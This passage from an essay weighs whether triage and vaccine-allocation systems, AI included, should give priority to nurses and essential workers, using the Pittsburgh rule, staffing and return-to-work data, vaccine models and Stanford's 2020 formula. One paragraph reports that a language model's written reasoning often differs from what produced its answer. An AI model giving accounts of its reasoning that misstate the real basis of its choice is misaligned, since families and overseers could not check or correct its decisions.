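Merit focus concerns who was to blame, and affiliation focus concerns whose side a patient is on. Neither concerns instrumental value, so a medic could score high on both without considering whether an injured surgeon would go on to save anyone.

Other researchers' later definitions of Hu's attributes make the gap clearer. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines high utilitarianism as saving as many lives as possible on medical grounds, and expressly excludes social role. It lists a patient's "utility" under low fairness, alongside high social status and personal ties to the decision-maker. Under these definitions, a hospital that wanted the system to count a nurse's future patients would have to set fairness to low, which would also favour the decision-maker's friends.

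Trust doesn't show that a weighting is just, either. A medic who puts his own unit first will probably trust an AI that does the same. A wounded civilian has no reason to trust it, and McVay's study included only people who give care. DARPA's *When should machines decide* describes the agency's aim as AI that people would trust "and not be foolish to do so". That is a better standard than trust alone, but whether the medic is foolish to trust the AI depends partly on whether his own priorities are good, and he can't learn that from a system that copies them.

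*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats delegation as a balance between an agent's values, its accuracy and the range of things it can do, so shared values alone are not enough to justify it. For a specific task, delegating to an accurate system can be the right choice even if its values differ a good deal from one's own. A doctor who wants the ventilator to go to the patient with the best chance of survival may do better with a tool that predicts survival well than with one that copies her own guesses.

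In the example, the clinician on duty might strongly favour her own colleagues. Software that copies her preferences would then give the ventilator to the nurse, the patient least likely to survive. When another clinician takes over at eight in the morning, the settings change, and the software would give it to the bookkeeper instead. Decisions also depend on who is on duty in hospitals without AI, but software that copies each clinician makes this part of official procedure.

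Medics seem to think that some settings should be off limits. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal danger than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group. Someone therefore has to decide which attributes users may adjust, a problem that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) raises for steerable models in general. If a hospital lets clinicians set their attitude to risk but not their attitude to nurses, it has made a rule about nurses and has little reason not to publish it.

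### Ignoring roles unless told otherwise

A system could also give roles no weight by default. On the Pittsburgh scale without the deduction for jobs, the bookkeeper and the driver tie at 2 and draw lots, and the nurse comes last at 3. Someone can support this default without believing that roles should never count, because they may think only that a machine should not be the one to start counting them.

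Germany's rules for automated driving are the best-known precedent. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules. The ninth prohibits software facing an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition, and from trading victims off against one another. The commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles kept the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. The commission didn't mention occupation, but programming a car to favor nurses would be hard to defend under either the rules or the law.

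The commission also gave a reason for being stricter with software than with people. A driver who kills one person to save several breaks the law, but a court may decide afterwards that the emergency meant he was not to blame. The commission thought it would be hard to turn that judgment into a general instruction written in advance. Similarly, people might forgive an exhausted doctor who picks her colleague over a stranger and still not want her choice programmed into every system that allocates ventilators.

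The ban on offsetting victims against one another is more natural for cars than for triage. A car that swerves endangers someone who was safe on the pavement, whereas the three patients are already dying and the hospital can save only one.

The developers of general-purpose models have published fairness principles that give little guidance on jobs. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, called for consistent standards in similar situations and no preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law requires it. A job is not usually a protected trait. The Model Spec also lets a model decide differently when relevant details differ, and people disagree about whether a nurse's job is a relevant detail. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes fairness, justice and equality in a long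 list of values to weigh, without ranking them. It also bars businesses from using Claude to discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics. Neither document gives a formula for allocating ventilators, so a hospital that wants its model to ignore jobs should tell it so.

Telling the system to disregard occupations may not be enough. Chen, Wang and their colleagues report an answer from a model that had to choose between a bomber who had stopped breathing and a badly injured bystander. They had told it to be highly utilitarian, which they define as judging by urgency, treatability and the use of resources. The model chose the bomber, partly because he might give the police information that would prevent further attacks. His better chance of survival was reason enough to choose him, so this argument may not have changed the outcome, but it could if two patients were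 as closely matched as the nurse and the bookkeeper in the original example. That is another reason to hide occupations from the system instead.

"Unless told otherwise" also leaves open who may give the instructions. If a paragraph of instructions can change the order of treatment, whoever writes it sets the weights. That might be the hospital's board or a contractor who configured the software. A relative should not be able to change the weights by typing that the patient is a nurse.

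A developer that gives social roles no weight by default in every hospital is still taking a position on how to weigh people, though it is probably the easiest position to explain to the families of patients who don't get help. In du Toit and Millum's example of a surgeon who would save five others, this policy leads to two and a half more deaths on average.

### Judging as a good professional would

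An experienced triage doctor would notice things that no rule mentions. She would see that the nurse will be away for a year, so giving the nurse priority would benefit nobody on the ward, and that risks of 30% and 45% are far apart even though they fall in the same Pittsburgh band. She might well choose the bookkeeper, then the driver, then the nurse. If an AI system can reason as well as she does, it seems perverse to stop it from using that judgment.

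Anthropic's constitution recommends something like this for Claude's work in general. Claude should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a human.

The table sets out what happens to the three patients. The last column gives the chance that whoever gets the ventilator survives.

| Where the weights come from | Who goes first | Who goes next | Chance of survival |
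|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's 2021 rule | Driver | Bookkeeper or nurse, by lot | 55% |
| A clinician who favours her colleagues | Nurse | Bookkeeper, then driver | 45% |
| No weight for roles | Bookkeeper or driver, by lot | The loser of the draw, then nurse | 62.5% |
| A professional's judgement | Bookkeeper | Driver, then nurse | 70% |

The last row looks best partly because the example assumes the professional judges well. She also uses the exact risks, while the first and third rows use Pittsburgh's wide bands. A system that ignored roles and used exact risks would pick the bookkeeper too. Much of the gap therefore comes from the bands rather than from who set the weights.

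Suppose the nurse will be back at work in two weeks, and the hospital has just closed beds because it is short of staff like her. The Pittsburgh rule would give the same order as before, because it assigns a fixed point for a job title whatever the circumstances. The system that ignores roles would also give the same order. The professional would reconsider and might put the nurse first.

Asking what a good professional would do doesn't settle these cases, because good professionals disagree about them. DARPA built a programme on that disagreement. Even the hospital committees in Shepherd and colleagues' own region disagreed about essential workers. A conscientious doctor could put the nurse first because of how she fell ill, even though she will be away for a year. Any single answer a model gives therefore favours some professionals' judgement over others'.

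It may be impossible to tell how an AI system chose whom to help. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the computation that produced its answer. The bookkeeper's family could read a page of careful medical argument and still not know whether the word "nurse" had determined the choice. Doctors also give misleading accounts of their reasons, but the family at least knows who gave the account.

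A good triage doctor also knows the limits of her job. She applies the hospital's policy if there is one, and if it produces an absurd result, she takes the case to someone authorised to make an exception. An AI system could do the same. It could rank the three patients by the published rule and tell the team that the first patient has a noticeably worse chance than the second, or that the nurse will be back within two weeks. This would keep most of the benefit of professional judgement without letting the system decide how much weight to give to being a nurse.

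### One weighting, repeated

The argument from scale is probably the best reason for holding a machine to a stricter standard than a person. A model that quietly favours nurses affects patients wherever hospitals use it, whereas a doctor who does the same affects only the patients on her shifts.

Suppose that 1,000 times in an epidemic, an essential worker and someone else tie for a ventilator. If doctors who favour workers decide half of these cases and doctors who toss a coin decide the rest, the workers get about 750 ventilators and the others 250. If one model decides every case, and it rates the worker as only slightly more likely to be the right choice but always returns its most likely answer, the workers get all 1,000. Ravichandran and colleagues had their models always return the most likely answer so that other researchers could reproduce the results, and a hospital might do the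 same for consistency. The model's slight preference would then work as an absolute rule that nobody had adopted.

When an AI system denies people help, they may also have no way to get a different decision elsewhere. A patient whom one doctor passes over might do better with another doctor or at another hospital, but if both hospitals use the same model, the second will make the same decision as the first. Anthropic's constitution describes a version of this problem, in which copies of a model are identical, so their choices are closely correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

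Copying each clinician's values would avoid this uniformity, but a patient's priority would then depend on who was on shift. Ignoring roles is also uniform, but everyone can at least know how much weight roles get.

Even before AI, one university's view of essential workers could have affected patients across the country, because so many hospitals adopted Pittsburgh's policy or planned to. But the policy was public, and other bioethicists read it and attacked it within months. Scale can also help with AI, because a test team can run thousands of invented patients through a model, change only their jobs, and count how often their priority order changes. Any correction to the model then applies everywhere it is used. No hospital could test its doctors this way, but the test is of little use unless somebody has first said what the right weight is.

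## Whether helping a worker saves other people

The multiplier argument rests on the factual claim that treating the nurse will eventually save more people than treating the bookkeeper. Whether this is true depends on a few quantities, not on what is fair, and researchers have measured some of those quantities reasonably well.

### The sums for a ventilator

Let s be the amount by which a ventilator raises a patient's chance of surviving. For the nurse, let r be the chance that, once saved, she gets back to work while the shortage lasts. Let m be the number of extra lives she then saves, compared with whoever would have replaced her. Giving her the ventilator saves, on average, this many lives:

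s(1 + rm)

The 1 stands for the nurse herself and rm for her later patients. The bookkeeper won't treat anyone, so for him the formula is just s.

In an invented case, help has a 40% chance of saving a nurse and a 50% chance of saving a bookkeeper. Helping either one saves the same number of lives on average if 0.4(1 + rm) = 0.5, where r is the chance that the nurse, if saved, returns to work in time and m is the number of extra people she would then save. This means rm has to be 0.25, so she would have to save an average of five extra people if her chance of returning in time is 5%, or 0.5 if it is 50%.

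When s is the same for both patients, the nurse comes first if rm is above zero. A hospital that uses jobs only to break ties therefore needs very little evidence of a multiplier effect, but one that moves a nurse ahead of patients with better chances needs to know roughly how big r and m are.

The condition "while the shortage lasts" also matters because dropping it would mean comparing whole careers, which is close to judging social worth. A nurse who recovers after the emergency may still help patients for decades, but if those decades counted, the bookkeeper's career would have to count as well.

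### How soon patients go back to work

Unoki, Sakuramoto and colleagues (2023), in *Return-to-Work Prevalence Among COVID-19 Patients After Receiving Intensive Care*, reviewed 20 studies of intensive care survivors. Of those who had jobs beforehand, about 49% were back at work within three months, 57% after four to six months and 64% after seven to twelve.

The earliest figure matters most for triage, but it is the least reliable. It comes from three studies with 73 patients in total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 84%. In one study, 10 of 11 Brazilian patients were working again at three months, while in another, 10 of 27 German patients were. Unoki and colleagues rated none of the 20 studies as high quality.

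A larger study, *Return to work and health-related quality of life up to 1 year*, found a slower start. Of its intensive care patients, 30% had at least partly returned to work at three months, 57% at six and 84% at twelve. Counting partial returns makes a big difference. *Six-Month Outcomes in COVID-19 ICU Patients and Their Family Members*, which followed 60 survivors, reports that 90% had not regained their earlier level of work after six months.

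Recovery was also slow before COVID-19. *Early mobilization and recovery in mechanically ventilated patients in the ICU* followed 77 ventilated patients who had been working, and only 29 (38%) had returned to work at six months. In Brazil, Mattioni, Dietrich and colleagues found that 61% of 316 previously employed patients had not returned to work at three months (*Return to work after discharge from the intensive care unit*, 2022).

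These were patients in general, not health workers. Many of the COVID-19 patients were around 60, so a nurse of 45 might do better. But she can't do physical work such as turning patients in bed from home, and a hospital may not want her back on night shifts while she is still exhausted. A reasonable guess for r is about 0.3 if the shortage lasts a little over three months, and more than half if it lasts over six. There is hardly any evidence for a shortage of a few weeks, but r is presumably close to zero.

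### What an absent nurse costs her patients

The best evidence on m comes from ordinary hospital wards. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, linked nurses' rosters to 626,313 admissions at four English hospital trusts between 2015 and 2020. They counted how many of each patient's first five days had fewer registered nurse hours per patient than the ward's own average. Each such day was associated with a 7.9% higher risk of death, after adjustment for the patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses.

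Suppose a ward has 20 recently admitted patients, each with a 5% chance of dying within a month. By this estimate, one short-staffed day leads to about 0.08 extra deaths, or one death for every 13 such days. Patients got an average of 4.67 hours of registered nurse time on short-staffed days, against 5.29 hours over all days. For 20 patients the gap is about 12 hours, or one long shift, so one nurse could plausibly make the difference.

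This gives a rough idea of how much work the nurse in the invented case would have to do to make up for her lower chance of survival. The last column allows for temporary staff covering her post. Griffiths and colleagues estimated that filling a gap with permanent nurses cuts the risk of death by 7.7%, compared with 4.1% for temporary nurses, so her return would add about half as much as it would if her post had been left empty.

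| Chance of returning in time (r) | Extra lives she must save (m) | Short-staffed days she must prevent, if nobody else would cover | The same, if temporary nurses would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | About 65 | About 140 |
| 30% | 0.8 | About 11 | About 23 |
| 57% | 0.4 | About 6 | About 12 |

In the top row, she has only a 5% chance of returning before the shortage ends, yet she would need to work full-time for 13 weeks before then, which is not believable. The lower rows are much less demanding, and they weaken the claim that the multiplier effect could never justify priority for a ventilator. The effect could be even larger in intensive care. If 40% of patients in a ten-bed unit die, the same proportional rise in risk means about 0.32 deaths for each short-staffed day, four times as many as on the ordinary ward.

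But these figures probably overstate a nurse's effect on patient deaths. Staffing can fall below a ward's average because the ward is crowded, and crowding may harm patients in other ways. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an earlier English study of 138,133 patients, found only a 3% rise in the risk of death for each day of below-average staffing. In Japan, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) examined 77,289 admissions in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* and linked higher mortality to understaffing in the day shift but not in the evening and night shifts. That would give a nurse who works nights an m of about zero, which is hard to believe, so the value of m is still unsettled.

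Some hospitals also have better replacements than others. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, used the same English data and assumed that agency staff would save 62% fewer lives than permanent staff. In a pandemic there may be no agency staff to hire.

### The sums for a vaccine

For a vaccine, r is not needed, because the worker is already at work. Another difference, which Giubilini, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) point out in *COVID-19 vaccine*, is that an intensive care bed might prevent one death, while one dose of vaccine can prevent many.

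Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older person has a 3% chance of catching the virus while waiting for a dose and a 5% chance of dying if infected. A worker has a 10% chance of catching it while waiting and a 0.1% chance of dying if infected. The vaccine works equally well in both.

Without it, the older person's risk of death is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, and the worker's is 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Judged by the person who gets the injection, the older person's dose does 15 times as much good. The worker's dose can catch up only if her infection would have cost other people their lives. If each worker infection costs others h lives, the two doses are equal when:

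0.10 × (0.001 + h) = 0.0015

So h has to be 0.014, or one death among other people for every 71 infected workers. If an older person's infection endangers others just as much, the threshold rises to 0.02, or one in 50.

An infected worker can cause deaths by being absent or by passing on the virus. For ward nurses, absence alone may be enough to justify vaccine priority. By the estimate above, one short-staffed day causes about 0.08 deaths, more than five times the threshold. Even with the lower English figure of 3% and a temporary nurse covering the shift, the estimate is about 0.014 deaths for a single day, and an infected nurse would normally be off for longer. The staffing evidence therefore supports the vaccine priority rather strongly, although it leaves the ventilator priority in doubt.

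Transmission matters most in care homes. By November 2020, skilled nursing facilities had reported about 470,000 cases and more than 67,000 deaths, or roughly one death for every seven cases, according to *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Dooling, 2020), slides for the US vaccine committee ACIP. At that rate, if one infected carer in ten gives the virus to one resident, each infected carer causes about 0.014 deaths on average, which meets the threshold even without counting the people the resident goes on to infect. Dooling also cited a simulation in which vaccinating a home's staff prevented more deaths there than vaccinating its residents.

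A shop worker mostly meets people who are less frail. If those who catch the virus from her have a 0.5% chance of dying, her infection has to lead to nearly three others, directly or through the people she infects, before her dose prevents as many deaths as the older person's. That can happen when the virus is spreading fast, but then the older person's risk is higher too.

### How often health workers caught and spread the virus

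The 10% infection risk in the example is realistic for hospital staff. *Transmission of community- and hospital-acquired SARS-CoV-2 in hospital settings in the UK* reports that 615 of 5,596 health workers (11%) at four teaching hospitals in Oxfordshire tested positive between January and October 2020. *The impact of testing and infection prevention and control strategies* cites other English estimates, which range from 15% to 45% for patient-facing staff and from 3% to 25% for all staff.

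Finding out who infected whom is harder. *Characterising within-hospital SARS-CoV-2 transmission events using epidemiological and viral genomic data* describes an attempt to do so at a large British hospital trust by comparing virus genomes from patients and staff and combining them with outbreak data. In the first wave, 31.6% of infections passed from one staff member to another, and 27.1% from one patient to another. By the winter of 2020–21, staff-to-staff infections had fallen to 12.9%, while patient-to-patient infections had risen to 52.1%.

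That leaves at most 41% of infections in the first wave, and 35% in the second, that could have passed between staff and patients in either direction. Vaccinating staff does not prevent patients from infecting each other. By the time vaccines arrived, the case for vaccinating hospital staff to reduce transmission was weaker than it had been in the spring, though the case for vaccinating them to prevent absences was just as strong.

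### What the vaccine models showed

The priority for non-medical essential workers was examined most closely in advance. On 30 October 2020, Biggerstaff showed ACIP a simulation that divided the US population by age, medical risk and occupation (*Modeling Strategies for the Initial Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines*, 2020). In the simulation, health workers got the vaccine first. The next 20 million courses went to either people aged 65 or older, adults with high-risk conditions, or essential workers, and after that all three groups shared the supply.

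Vaccinating older people first averted about 1% to 4% more deaths than starting with workers or high-risk adults, and 2% to 11% more if the vaccine prevented illness but not infection. Starting with workers or high-risk adults averted about 1% to 5% more infections than starting with older people. In Dooling's update on 23 November, which assumed a more effective vaccine, starting with older people averted 0.5% to 2% more deaths, or 2% to 6.5% more if the vaccine didn't stop infection.

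The committee's work group called these differences minimal and gave all three groups the same mark for science. It gave essential workers the highest mark for ethics, partly because of a "multiplier effect". All 14 voting members agreed to put these workers in phase 1b, according to CDC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2020). The reasons in the minutes are that minority groups do much of this work and that the workers are exposed to the virus, not that protecting them has a multiplier effect.

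The differences were small partly because of the simulation's design. At 10 million injections a week, 20 million two-dose courses would last four weeks, after which the three plans converged. The simulation also covered only half of the multiplier effect. It included the people whom workers would infect, but not any deaths from staff shortages at power stations or food plants, which nobody had estimated.

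In December the committee settled on front-line workers together with people aged 75 or older. *Modeling strategies for the allocation of SARS-CoV-2 vaccines in the United States* (Walker, Paul and colleagues, 2022) later simulated a similar combination. In the simulation, this plan averted 22.6% of deaths, compared with 22.8% for starting with everyone aged 65 or older. But half of the plan's doses went to people aged 75 or older, who were the most likely to die, so the similar result is only weak evidence about the effect of vaccinating workers.

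Other models give different results, mostly because their builders made different assumptions. *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues, 2021) tested five plans based on age alone. The best plan for preventing deaths depended on R₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. When R₀ was 1.3 or higher, vaccinating people over 60 first prevented the most deaths. When it was 1.2 or lower, starting with people aged 20 to 49 prevented more, because slowing the spread protected older people better than vaccinating them did. The model didn't include occupation, so it can't show whether a 40-year-old bus driver should be vaccinated before a 40-year-old accountant.

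*Dynamic prioritization of COVID-19 vaccines when social distancing is limited* includes essential workers in its model and finds that older essential workers are a key group to vaccinate. The model lets priorities change as the epidemic goes on, and it assumes that essential workers can't cut their contacts as much as people over 60 can. In *Vaccine rollout strategies*, vaccinating essential workers straight after the over-80s greatly reduced infections, hospital admissions and deaths. Vaccinating younger people sooner, whatever their jobs, did about as well on everything except deaths. Some of the apparent benefit of choosing by role therefore comes from choosing younger people with many contacts.

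*Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* (Islam, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest search. It divided Americans into 17 groups and compared 17.5 million orders for vaccinating them. The official plan led to only 0.19% more deaths than the best one. Health workers belonged in the first phase whether the aim was to minimise deaths, years of life lost, cases or infections. The study excluded in advance any plan that put people in high-contact jobs after others of the same age and health, so it can't show whether workers should come before those people. That rule did not require putting workers ahead of older people, but even the plan with the fewest deaths put health workers without any medical condition ahead of most people over 75.

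### What the priority achieved

All of these are forecasts or simulations. Nobody seems to have measured how many lives governments saved by giving workers priority, and research since 2023 mostly looks at related questions. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka, 2024) reviews vaccine models with a focus on age. *Dynamic Vaccine Allocation for Control of Human-Transmissible Disease* (Lyu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares the actual American allocation with a better one, but by state and age rather than by job.

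A New York City simulation comes closer. In *How severe would prioritization-induced bottlenecks need to be offset the benefits*, saving 3,000 lives takes 83,000 vaccinations a day without priorities and 50,000 if people over 65 and essential workers go first. The advantage disappears if prioritizing people slows the programme by half. This gives some support to the British committee's worry about delay, though only a very badly run programme would slow down that much. The simulation treats older people and workers as one priority group, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from prioritizing workers.

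The closest real-world evidence comes from care homes. *Measures to Prevent and Control COVID-19 in Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a review of earlier research, includes a study of 15,042 American homes. Before the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021, homes where an additional 10% of staff were vaccinated had fewer cases and deaths among residents. This link disappeared during the Omicron period. It may also partly reflect other differences, since homes that persuade their staff to accept a vaccine may be better run in other ways. Vaccinating carers probably protected residents for a time, but most of this evidence dates from after vaccines had stopped being rationed, so it doesn't show how much was gained by vaccinating carers some weeks earlier.

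Comparing American states could provide a better test, since Florida and Texas put everyone over 65 ahead of most essential workers and others did not. Researchers would have to account for differences between states in age, vaccine refusal and restrictions, which would not be easy.

### What an AI system would have to estimate

A system that applied the multiplier argument to individual patients would need every number in the formulas, and most of those numbers are much less certain than the medical risks that triage software already predicts.

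| Quantity | Best evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in survival from a ventilator (s) | Medical risk scores | Moderate, since the scores predict who will die rather than how much treatment helps |
| Return to work in time (r) | Follow-up of intensive care survivors, few of them known to be health workers | Very large: 15% to 84% at three months, and nobody knows how long the shortage will last |
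| Extra lives saved (m) | Staffing studies on English and Japanese wards | Large: a 3% to 8% rise in risk for each short-staffed day, and about half of that with temporary cover |
| A worker's risk of infection | Tests of hospital staff | Large between hospitals: 3% to 45% |
| Risk of death if infected | Case and death records by age | Small for age groups, larger for individuals |
| Lives lost among others per infected worker (h) | Care home studies and virus genomes | Very large, and it changes with the workplace and the variant |

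For ventilators, the estimates are too uncertain to show which patient to choose. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example has s = 0.4 and the bookkeeper has s = 0.5, but r could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 and m anywhere from 0.2 to 2. Saving the nurse is then worth between 0.40 and 0.64 lives. The bookkeeper's 0.5 falls inside that range, so either choice could save more lives. Software that reported only 0.47, calculated from its best guesses, would hide this uncertainty.

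Better data would narrow the range of estimates. Hospital rosters show which shifts have no cover, and software could read them far faster than a triage team could. It could then distinguish an intensive care nurse whom nobody can replace from one whose colleagues have already filled her shifts, though it still couldn't predict when the epidemic would end.

Vaccines are easier because planners choose between groups, and errors about individuals partly cancel out. The system only needs to estimate how likely carers are, on average, to infect residents, and it can revise that estimate every week as test results come in. If a new variant meant that vaccinated carers passed on the virus as easily as unvaccinated ones, h would still include the shifts they missed, but the part that came from protecting residents from infection would no longer be a reason to put carers first.

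## Whether roles can be defined and checked fairly

An estimate of how many lives the average care worker saves is useful only if the system can tell who is a care worker. Someone has to decide which jobs count and check whether a particular person does one of them. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from vaccine allocation, because hospitals rarely had to apply their ventilator rules.

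### How the list of essential workers grew

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency, issued the main American list of essential workers on 19 March 2020. According to its *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020), the early versions mainly helped officials decide who could still go to their workplaces during lockdowns. A company that was not on the list might have to close, so many companies fought to get on it, and nobody had much reason to keep it short.

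*What makes a business essential?* (Natter, 2020) describes how some industries got themselves listed as essential. The first version of the list left out coal, and the industry got it added after arguing that hospitals need reliable power. Gun makers, gun shops and shooting ranges were added to a revised version after lobbying, and laundromats were added after the company Laundrylux hired a lobbying firm. By April 2020 the list covered as many as 62 million workers, about two in five Americans on a payroll. *Lobbyists Mobilize for Priority Access to Coronavirus Vaccine* (The Intercept, 2020) reports that the August version even included people who make fragrances.

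Including many jobs on a list does little harm to other workers when the list only determines who may leave home, but when it determines who is vaccinated first, each added job makes everyone else wait longer. Many industry groups asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to use the same list for vaccines, although MultiState, a government relations firm, warned that there were not enough doses for such a broad group.

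Zoos, pesticide makers, banks and press photographers asked for early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine. Transport Topics' *Uber, Others Jockey for Early COVID-19 Vaccine Access for Workers* notes that labour groups argued either that their members were highly exposed, as with flight attendants, or that society needed them at work, as with bank tellers. Almost anyone whose job involves meeting the public can make one of these claims. The Consumer Brands Association, whose members make products from toilet paper to soda, told KFF Health News that 1.7 million of their 2.3 million employees were essential.

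A lobbyist's claim can be true. The meat industry's trade group wrote in a letter that many of the industry's workers were immigrants, poor or from minorities, and outbreaks in meat plants had been severe. But two of the largest companies it represented faced lawsuits accusing them of failing to provide protective equipment. Workers without a trade group have nobody to write such a letter for them. For example, *Incarcerated workers*, a study of 53 American prison systems, interprets the federal tiers as placing prisoners who wash hospital laundry in the first tier, but few people think of these prisoners as health workers.

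States also disagreed about which workers to prioritize. *A Rapid Review of COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization in the U.S* (Jain, Schwarz and Lorgelly, 2021) compared the vaccine plans of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., in February and early March 2021. Only 37 included front-line essential workers, and 12 of those ranked them lower than federal advice did. The remaining essential workers were included in 22. Federal officials had called in January for giving age more priority, and according to *A database of US state policies to mitigate COVID-19*, 39 states eventually put everyone aged 65 or older ahead of essential workers. A grocery clerk's place in the queue therefore depended on the state and the month, and software that applied these rules would have needed updating every few weeks.

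Even "health worker" is hard to define. A reader named Reynolds, commenting on the essay that The Hastings Center published against ventilator priority, described how his hospital's ethics committee had tried. Intensive care nurses clearly qualified, but the committee could not decide about school nurses, outpatient pharmacists, hospital dieticians or the people who deliver medical gas. It gave up on the priority for practical rather than philosophical reasons.

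### Which workers gain

Priority for health workers can favour people who are already well off. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) makes this case against the US vaccine plan. Persad had also helped write the 2020 article that put front-line workers first. The plan's first tier was so broad that it included laboratory scientists who never met a patient. Minorities are underrepresented among doctors and nurses. Low-paid hospital staff, many of them from minorities, also qualified, but fewer of them took the vaccine. The paper concludes that the broad definition produced large racial gaps in vaccination.

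They also doubt that health workers needed the extra protection more than other people did. Health workers ran a higher risk of infection at work than most people, but they usually had better access to free protective equipment than other essential workers. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above that expected in a normal year, did not differ significantly between health workers and front-line workers in other fields.

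The opposing argument is that priority for low-paid essential workers reaches people whom other rules miss. This was one of the University of Pittsburgh's reasons for its priority point, and the argument is strongest against ranking by age. About 10% of white Americans are 75 or older, compared with under 5% of minorities, so giving priority to people 75 and older gives white people roughly twice the access. Yet before vaccines arrived, Black, Hispanic and Native American people under 65 died of COVID-19 at substantially higher rates than white people of the same age. In Chicago's first wave, 62.8% of those who died were Black, though fewer than a third of the city's residents are Black.

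Both arguments can be right because they are about different workers. A tier for surgeons and a tier for grocery clerks have opposite effects on inequality, and a single tier for "essential workers" combines them. Jobs are also a poor way to identify disadvantaged people. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 adults in a poor district have essential jobs, and 200 of the 1,000 in a rich district do. A rule based on jobs would give priority to 500 people, 40% of whom live in the rich district. It would miss the other 700 adults in the poor district, including a retired bus driver and a cleaner who lost her job in the first lockdown.

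### The Stanford formula

A role rule can go badly wrong even when everyone in the queue works for the same organisation, as happened at Stanford's hospitals in December 2020. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) announced a first shipment of 3,900 doses for the main hospital and 975 for a smaller one. Stanford had more than 35,000 people to vaccinate. Stanford promised to start with those who cared for patients in "higher acuity settings", where the sickest are treated.

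Stanford built a formula to rank staff for COVID-19 vaccination, with higher scores meaning earlier doses. As the AI Incident Database describes it, each person got points for age, for job, and under the state health department's guidelines, up to a maximum of 3.48. People gained points if they were about 65 or older, or about 25 or younger. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), the job points depended on how common COVID-19 was in a person's role and department, what share of tests there came back positive, and that role's share of all Stanford's tests. According to the article, it was hard to see how the first two differed, or how the third measured anyone's risk.

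The formula put almost all of Stanford's residents and fellows, its doctors in training, near the back of the line. They rotate between units, so they had no fixed "location" in the records, and Palo Alto Online (2020) reports that they believed this had given them zero points. Their age also counted against them, because a typical resident of 29 is too old for the bonus for the youngest staff and decades too young for the one for the oldest. Meanwhile, some senior doctors who had been seeing patients by video from home qualified for the first doses.

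Only seven of Stanford's 1,300 or so residents and fellows were on the list for its first 5,000 vaccine doses. A simple lottery among all 35,000 staff would have picked about 180 residents and fellows. Stanford was using all 5,000 as first doses while it waited for weekly deliveries, so they were enough for 5,000 people, not the 2,500 that BigDATAwire estimated by allowing two doses each.

Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) quotes a letter that the chief residents sent on Thursday 17 December. They understood that Stanford's leaders had found the error on Tuesday and decided not to change the plan. On Friday the residents protested at the hospital, more than 100 of them according to early reports and more than 200 according to a later one. A manager told the crowd that the algorithm "clearly didn't work".

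Stanford apologised, but its leaders explained the error in different ways. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports two of their explanations. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said people had mistaken drafts meant for review for final lists, but would not say whether leaders already knew of an error. Mary Leonard, the paediatrics chair, said the formula had put most residents among the first 10,000 people, and that leaders had not realised almost none would be among the first 5,000. If the chief residents were right about Tuesday, at least some leaders did realise this and chose to go ahead.

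The first correction was chaotic, with Stanford giving doses that Friday evening to whoever queued until the supply ran out. One resident waited 90 minutes for hers. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had their first dose. Stanford dropped the formula and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. Its new method gave more weight to where people worked, with three levels of exposure. Department and education leaders also decided that faculty with places in the first round would wait until front-line trainees had been vaccinated.

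Stanford's software worked as its designers specified. In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, Ross and Brodwin (2020) stress that it used rules written by people and did not learn from data. The AI Incident Database lists its technique as machine learning, but the same entry describes it as a rules-based formula. The table separates the calculation from the decisions behind it.

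| What the software did | What people had decided |
|---|---|
| Added points for being old or very young | Age should count heavily, even among staff who worked from home |
| Gave residents no points for location | A blank in the records should count as no exposure |
| Scored people by role and department | Records of usual work were good enough, without checking who was on the wards that month |
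| Sorted everyone by total score | The list could go out as it was |

Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher quoted in Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, thinks Stanford's vaccine formula gave too much weight to people's risk of serious illness and too little to their risk of catching the virus. He adds that "no one should hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'" that they designed.

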